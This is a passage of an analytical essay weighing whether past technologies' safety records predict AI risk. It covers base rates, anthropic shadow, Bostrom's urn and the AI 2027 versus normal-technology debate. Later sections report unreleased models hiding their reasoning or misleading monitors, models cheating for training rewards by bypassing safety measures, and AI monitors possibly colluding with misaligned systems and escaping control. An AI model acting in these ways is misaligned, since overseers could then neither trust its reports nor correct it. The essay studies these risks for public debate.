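In the second row, adding three of the most dangerous inventions in history oddly makes the next technology look safer, because the formula treats a narrow escape the same as an easy one. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would require a record of 299 major technologies, all survivable, and there haven't been that many.

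Even the 12 percent figure is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent and similar. Bekar and colleagues stress that general-purpose technologies overlap and interact. Electricity made computers possible, and computers made the internet possible. Whether societies survived these technologies may also have depended on a shared condition, such as peace between the great powers. The 24 technologies may therefore provide far fewer than 24 independent tests.

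The cases aren't similar either. The wheel could not have killed everyone, so the fact that people survived it is no evidence about a technology that could. Nielsen (2024) argues that as people understand the world better, the damage that a small group can do tends to grow. If so, the recent cases are the most relevant. Only about five of the 24 came into use after the Second World War, and with five cases the bound rises to 45 percent.

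The result also depends on whose survival counts. One of the 24 technologies is the three-masted sailing ship, which opened the world's oceans to European trade. Bostrom observes that the inventions that carried European power overseas destroyed indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia. If the ship counts as a failure, the upper bound rises from 12 to 18 percent.

### Where confidence could come from

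We can know without these statistics that a car crash won't end civilization, because a crash releases a limited amount of energy and doesn't spread to the next city. Such knowledge can justify a low prior for catastrophe, which is the probability someone assigns to it before looking at the record. Someone with a low prior can reasonably be confident that a technology is survivable after only four cases, or none.

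Suppose someone's prior for a catastrophe is one in 1,000, and they hold it as firmly as if they had seen 1,000 technologies, one of which ended in disaster. Four more clean cases change the estimate to

1 / (1,000 + 4) ≈ 0.1 percent

Someone who began with no idea, and treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would use the same four cases to reach

1 / (4 + 2) ≈ 17 percent

The two people have seen the same history, yet their estimates differ by a factor of about 170. The first person may well be right, but nearly all of that person's confidence comes from their prior.

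A good prior usually comes from understanding how something works. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give the example of a black hole hitting the Earth. Astronomers can be confident that this won't happen soon because they know roughly what is in our part of the galaxy, and they couldn't get that confidence from the Earth's own history.

People may not yet understand a new technology well enough to judge its dangers, as when chemists introduced CFCs. Experts can also dismiss a technology that does work. Nielsen (2024) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also suspects that people's training shapes what they expect. In his view, many economists doubt that a catastrophic discovery is possible because they have little sense of what might remain undiscovered in the physical world,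 while physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics.

### Does survival count as evidence?

A more basic objection is that the record could hardly have included a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković and his co-authors use the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that no survivor could find in their own past. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the same argument could apply to inventions.

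Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Among the worlds where people are still alive, the share that went through the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a one in two chance of happening (P = 0.5) and people have a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1), the chance that survivors will find one in their past is 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. Survivors who judged the danger by that record would put it 5.5 times too low. The error grows as Q falls. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

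In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors will tend to find unusually few disasters in their past. But long survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

The 5.5 example can be used to check this. Suppose that people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which they survived. The chance of that history is

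11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × Q

If eruptions happen in half of all periods, this comes to about 0.05 percent. If they happen in one period out of eleven, it is about 3.9 percent, or 72 times as high. The low rate that survivors see in their past is therefore a much better guess than the high one. Q doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both figures equally.

Thomas illustrates the point with a fishing net. Someone whose net has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, so the catch is no evidence of whether the pond has small ones. But if a careful designer had made the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike people on Earth, she would survive to record a fatal eruption. But she and they have seen the same eruptions, so they should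 reach the same estimate. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute the step in this argument about how to reason when the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, applies the question to the Cold War. SSA is the self-sampling assumption, which tells people to reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. In the example, the risk that a cold war would cause extinction was either 99 percent or 10 percent, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone who finds themselves living afterwards can work out the probability that the risk was high:

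(0.01 × ½) / (0.01 × ½ + 0.90 × ½) ≈ 1.1 percent

The halves cancel, so the answer is the same as it would be without any special correction for survivorship.

Thomas's case seems stronger, and if he is right, humanity's survival so far does count as evidence. But he assumes a long record, and even if we accept his argument, four technologies leave the upper bound on the risk at 53 percent.

### Bostrom's urn

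Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and he says this is because "we have just been lucky", not because of careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists not to publish, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the secret. Sooner or later, extortionists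 or people who wanted to see what would happen would have begun destroying cities.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and at least a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or something equally bad. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

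Nielsen (2023) isn't convinced by the argument that such an easy route to destruction, if it existed, would already have arisen in nature. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while a scientist who understands the subject can search in the right place. But he objects to treating danger as a fixed property of an invention, as the colour of a ball suggests. A virus that devastates one population may hardly affect another that is already immune. The danger also depends on whether people develop a defence before or after the weapon.

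Nielsen describes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even with today's weak controls, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He used to believe something like this, but now expects people to discover easy recipes for catastrophe eventually if present institutions continue. The mathematician John von Neumann was more hopeful in 1955, writing that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". His argument from the record has the same weakness as the others, because none of those earlier tests involved weapons that could kill most of humanity.

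The hypothesis is also almost impossible to refute, because it has no deadline. However many harmless technologies people invent, the next ball could still be black. We can't infer much from the hypothesis about any particular technology, because if the urn does contain a black ball, it might be the next one drawn or the ten-thousandth.

Bostrom's remedy is at least as controversial. He argues that a general ability to deal with black balls would require constant surveillance of the whole world, though he leaves open whether this would be desirable overall. A government with that much power could cause a catastrophe of its own. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related argument that restricting AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure.

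### A tension in the normal-technology essay

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is "no useful reference class". An insurer can price a policy using past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but they think forecasters of AI risk have no comparable record or rules to work from. Yet they also expect AI to follow established patterns because it is sufficiently similar to past technologies. If those technologies are too different from AI to support an estimate of the danger, it isn't obvious at first why they are similar enough to support optimism.

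Their best defence is that people can learn from history how something happens without learning how often it happens. They can learn from the fire insurers and their wiring rules without treating electricity as a random sample of technologies. They can ask which organisation pays for the damage from a new technology, and whether it has the power to prevent that damage. They can also check whether companies need to reorganise as much to benefit from AI as factories did to benefit from electric motors.

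There is also more evidence about how fast technologies spread than about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Economists have measured how long many technologies took to spread through the economy, but none has ended civilization, so there are no cases from which to calculate a rate. It is therefore consistent to use the past to estimate the speed of adoption and refuse to use it to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

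But this defence limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can conclude. Insurers could learn from many small fires, so their example is not much help with a danger that isn't preceded by smaller accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome, the middle of the range of possibilities. If there were a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the median outcome would still be a world without one, so they could be right about what will probably happen even if the risk were far too high to accept.

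### The base-raters of March 2020

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, objects to the way they set some risks apart as "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for risks that might turn out to be zero once researchers know more. They apply it to catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions, but not to nuclear war.

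The group replies that nuclear war is hard to estimate too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, is only a starting point, because an estimate based on it alone wouldn't change even if a president announced a nuclear attack on live television.

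The AI Futures Project takes its main example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were increasing and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, though he was becoming more worried. The AI Futures Project argues that people should have acted on their best guess at the time, and that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason for people to act as if they were safe.

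One example can't settle which method is better. The group raises this problem itself, citing the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The American swine flu programme of 1976 also prepared for a danger that never came, in that case an epidemic. The group's argument also goes too far if it implies that Narayanan and Kapoor would do nothing about speculative risks, since many of the resilience measures they propose would help whether or not the danger is real.

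People who relied on base rates in 2020 had arguably chosen the wrong one. There had been at least four influenza pandemics since 1918, about one every 25 years, and by early March the new virus was already in dozens of countries. A pandemic was not a rare outcome for a respiratory virus that had spread that far. Daily case counts were also available, and they should have outweighed any general rule about how slowly the world changes. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such evidence in principle, since they expect AI to follow the old patterns only when no specific evidence suggests otherwise.

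## Does the record carry over to AI?

For more than a year, critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have offered evidence that AI will not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. The dispute has narrowed, and both sides now agree that one development would make cars and electricity a poor guide to AI.

### Who sets the pace of adoption?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that criticised Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of speculative risks, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared two weeks later, and the group replied to it that summer.

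Narayanan and Kapoor found that most tools for predicting people's behaviour in hospitals and courts still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because mistakes there are dangerous. One newer tool, for detecting sepsis, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project answered that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious institutions. Doctors can use a chatbot without asking their hospital, and the project cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cited a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

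In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and for what, not on access alone. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Most doctors in an American survey used AI, but often to transcribe their notes. About 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

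Those figures are a fair answer on hospitals, but the AI Futures Project cares most about use by government, the military and AI companies. An AI company can use its newest model for research without anyone's permission, so slow adoption in hospitals won't delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside obstacles would still limit what the improved systems could do, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

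### When AI would stop being normal

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect people to move to other tasks when AI automates one, and industries to hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems.

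They also agree that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. The three AI 2027 authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for when it would be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build it just by enlarging today's models. They think such a system would have to learn from the real world, which would slow it down.

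The historical record can't settle that disagreement. It shows how people responded to machines they operated and repaired. No car or power station could do the work of the engineers and regulators trying to make it safer, so the record doesn't show what happens when a technology can do that work.

One of the joint predictions is already in doubt. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A person was still involved, so the two sides could dispute whether AI made the discovery independently. Progress is also uneven. Kapoor and colleagues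 reported the same month that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones.

### Restrict the models or strengthen the defences?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised the normal-technology essay and thought the economy fitted it so far, with average growth and American unemployment under 5 percent. But he wrote that although cars changed the world, "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He cited a forecast by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

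Thompson concluded that AI is "abnormal", according to the reply Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in June. He argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not foresee, which would justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies release.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption, though it protects jobs, doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can do harm without retraining staff or reorganising a company. The slow spread of earlier technologies therefore gives little reason for reassurance about deliberate misuse. Their argument about misuse rests instead on resilience and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

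Biological weapons are one of their examples. AI may make the necessary information easier to find, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They can also look for gaps in the controls by asking trusted experts to try to make something dangerous with AI's help. These measures would help whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker didn't use one.

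Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it does three things: act on expected harm before anyone has demonstrated it, burden someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. Measures with either of the first two features have a better record than their essay suggests. The United States banned CFC spray cans before anyone had measured the damage to the ozone layer. Car safety standards put the burden on manufacturers even when a driver had caused the crash, and they saved many lives. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, and both measures went through ordinary government procedures. Still, it is hard to see why either feature should count heavily against a rule for AI companies.

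They acknowledge that resilience, their own remedy, requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is not known for being good at this. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani called resilience the most neglected defence, which is a reasonable argument for more of it. But a prediction that societies will adjust holds only if institutions are already building resilience or soon will be.

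### Faults that tests miss

Latent harm is the least disputed of the three kinds. Both sides say in the Asterisk statement that alignment, meaning training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations, is unsolved. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect.

Some undetected faults are simply rare. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 10,000. The chance that the tests reveal nothing is

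(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90 percent

If the public then gives the model a million tasks a day, the model will do something harmful about ten times a day. Somebody will probably notice, and the developer can correct the problem. This is how airlines find rare faults, and it supports the normal-technology view.

More use helps much less if a model behaves well because it has detected a test, since more tests would then give more false reassurance. Researchers took decades to find the harm from leaded petrol, but testing a child's blood did not change the amount of lead in it. According to Mills, people familiar with the most advanced unreleased models say the models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading account of it for the humans monitoring them.

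Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control a system without first aligning it. They would give it as little access as possible, monitor what it does and require human approval for important steps. A ground-fault interrupter similarly cuts the power without anyone having to know which appliance will fail. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable early on, but expects them to fail against systems much more capable than their operators. It compares the problem to espionage, where even an agency with excellent computer security has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. An AI assigned to monitor another AI might cooperate with it if both are misaligned.

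The answer therefore depends on how capable AI systems become, because a capable enough system might learn to get around its safeguards, whereas electric current can't learn to get around a circuit interrupter. For today's models, both sides give much the same advice, which is to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

AI can also do latent harm through the way people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that AI companions and the effects of flattering chatbots, including delusions that some call "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise. The widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by September 2025. The harms from companions and flattering chatbots look more like those of social media than those of lead, and researchers will have the same trouble separating cause from effect as they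 have had with social media.

### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model from everyone at once, much as regulators grounded the 737 MAX. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can copy them and run the model, and no company or government can be sure of deleting every copy. Releasing a safer version doesn't change the copies people already have, and people can retrain the model to remove its original safeguards.

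Publishing a model's weights need not harm anybody, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, the usual last resort of withdrawing it is gone. PCBs had a similar problem, since most of the equipment that contained them was already in use when production stopped. Published weights add a further difficulty because, unlike that equipment, they can be copied.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not dispute this, but they argue that holding models back gains very little time. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what is widely available, and there is no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium for governments to control. To delay the spread longer, governments would have to license models, restrict published weights and perhaps limit where researchers could work. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

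The AI Futures Project is closer to them on this than its reputation suggests. It expects the big companies' models to reach a dangerous level before open models do, and it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving those companies alone.

If the gap really is only a few months, resilience will also be harder to achieve. The shortest adjustment lag among the main historical cases was about two years, for the DC-10's cargo door, and both the fault and the remedy were already known. Defenders who start work when a dangerous ability first appears will usually be too late. Screening DNA orders could still help if it is already in place by then, which is why the neglect that Kapoor and Narayanan describe matters so much.

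### The first large failure

The AI Futures Project fears that people may get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. If a misaligned system became capable enough to escape human control, nobody could take it out of service and wait for an investigation, as regulators can with aircraft.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply, as they did about the robot sent for paperclips, that a seriously faulty system would fail in minor work first. The AI Futures Project answers with the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In 2025 its developer told it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how it would interpret the instruction, and it began calling itself "MechaHitler" in public. The developer took Grok down briefly and then put it back.

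Both sides can use this example. It shows that a company will release a system to millions of people without the careful trials that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the failure was also small, embarrassing and visible to everyone within hours, as they would predict.

The harder problem is whether small failures have the same cause as the large one. Studying a chatbot that misunderstands an instruction can help engineers prepare for a later system that misunderstands a more important one. It helps them much less with a system that understands its instructions and conceals what it is doing. Better precursors may already exist. Mills reports that as models become more capable, they get better at earning rewards in training by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. If the fear of a catastrophe is justified, that behaviour could be a warning like the DC-10 incident over Windsor.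 But the people in charge did too little after Windsor, even though that incident had the same cause as the later crash.

Each side also thinks the other's plan could fail all at once. Kapoor and Narayanan say that keeping models out of the wrong hands makes everything depend on one barrier, so they would spread defences across society. The AI Futures Project doubts that a world with more uncontrolled AI would be easier to protect. It asks whether a government could cut off a terrorist group's money faster in a world with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

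The sides do agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making, so that a first failure does less damage.

### Ten doublings in three years

The research organisation METR measures AI by its "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks this is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that continued while a legislature spent three years passing a law, the horizon would go through

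36 / 3.6 = 10 doublings

and grow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times longer. The table applies the same rate to some of the quicker responses in the historical record.

| Response | Months | Doublings at METR's rate | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA order on DC-10 doors, after Windsor | 21 | 5.8 | About 60 times |
| Federal Aviation Act, after the Grand Canyon collision | 26 | 7.2 | About 150 times |
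| Montreal Protocol, after the report of the ozone hole | 28 | 7.8 | About 220 times |
| A law that takes three years | 36 | 10 | About 1,000 times |

None of the earlier technologies changed this fast. Airliners changed little over those 26 months, so a rule that suited the old ones also suited the new ones. Lawmakers who start writing an AI law today may be writing it for systems that nobody will be using when it takes effect.

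The size of the growth is uncertain, and the trend could end. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. Even so, growth over three years would be about 550 times if the doubling time were 10 percent longer, and about 2,200 times if it were 10 percent shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

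METR's tasks also tend to have answers that are easy to check, while much real work doesn't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of task length based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He has no comparable data for Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

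Even a real increase in AI capability doesn't produce an equal increase in impact, because adoption and diffusion don't speed up by the same amount. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

The table therefore exaggerates the problem for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses. It is more relevant to harms that don't, including misuse by a small group and the loss of control over a system inside an AI company. It would be best to compare the speed of lawmaking with the growth of harm, but METR's chart doesn't measure harm or the defences against it.

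### Driverless cars in California

The quickest response to AI so far concerns driverless cars, which resemble an older technology. On May 18, 2026, driverless Waymo cars drove into construction zones on California freeways. Restrictions and corrections followed, including a recall of nearly 4,000 cars, but in November three Waymo cars entered another closed construction area, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways until it shows it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

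The ban came less than six months after the May incidents. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that, according to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions near the Highway 101 construction site. So the department treated a near miss as a warning, which the FAA failed to do near Washington's airport. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the ban did not apply.

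This is good evidence that institutions can respond quickly to AI when conditions are very favourable. Other drivers could film the mistakes. One company was responsible, it needed a permit, and it could take all its cars off the freeway without leaving a city's residents stranded. The first correction failed, but that mattered less because the second failure was also small.

A fast response isn't always the best one. Kapoor and colleagues consider driverless cars safer than human drivers and cite resistance to them as an example of protecting the status quo at society's expense. If they are right, a long ban could lead to more deaths by putting people back in ordinary cars. But a ban that covers only freeways, and only until the company fixes a specific fault, is much milder than the resistance they had in mind.

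Narayanan and Kapoor argue that two decades of cautious road tests of self-driving cars show that the need for safety limits the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It attributes the delay mostly to how inefficiently older AI learned, and says future systems may need far less experience.

### The White House accord

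The White House's main response to general-purpose AI includes no equivalent of California's driving permit. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The administration's AI task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31 each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Companies face no penalty for missing that deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for the companies' controls and reviews by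 their boards are due in January.

This is fast compared with the historical record. In June, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on auditing, although both camps wanted it. Six months later, the companies have a date for hiring auditors.

But hiring an auditor does not in itself reduce harm, so the adjustment lag has not ended yet. America's voluntary standards for the power grid took almost four decades to become binding. The auditors' independence also matters. Manufacturers helped pay for Underwriters Laboratories' early tests of electrical equipment, and those tests were useful, partly because insurers wanted honest results. Ethyl also paid for research on leaded petrol, but it had good reason to prefer reassuring answers.

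### What outsiders can see

Auditors will need access to models that the public can't use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

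OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The last point is a problem for the argument that risks arise when people deploy AI, because a company that uses a model for its own research has deployed it, even if the public never sees it.

The employees' fears resemble those in Dan Applegate's 1972 memo about the DC-10's door. Unlike his warning, which stayed inside his company, theirs reached the press before any disaster. But the sources are anonymous, and readers can't inspect the tests they describe, so it is hard to judge how serious the failures were.

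Some outsiders do get a closer look. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern because it might speed up the race that worries both camps. But the redactions also prevent other researchers from checking METR's reasoning the way Robertson and others checked Peltzman's work on car safety.

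A year earlier, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team had agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They wanted the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety tests and incidents. Under the accord, the companies have promised to hire people who will see more of this information.
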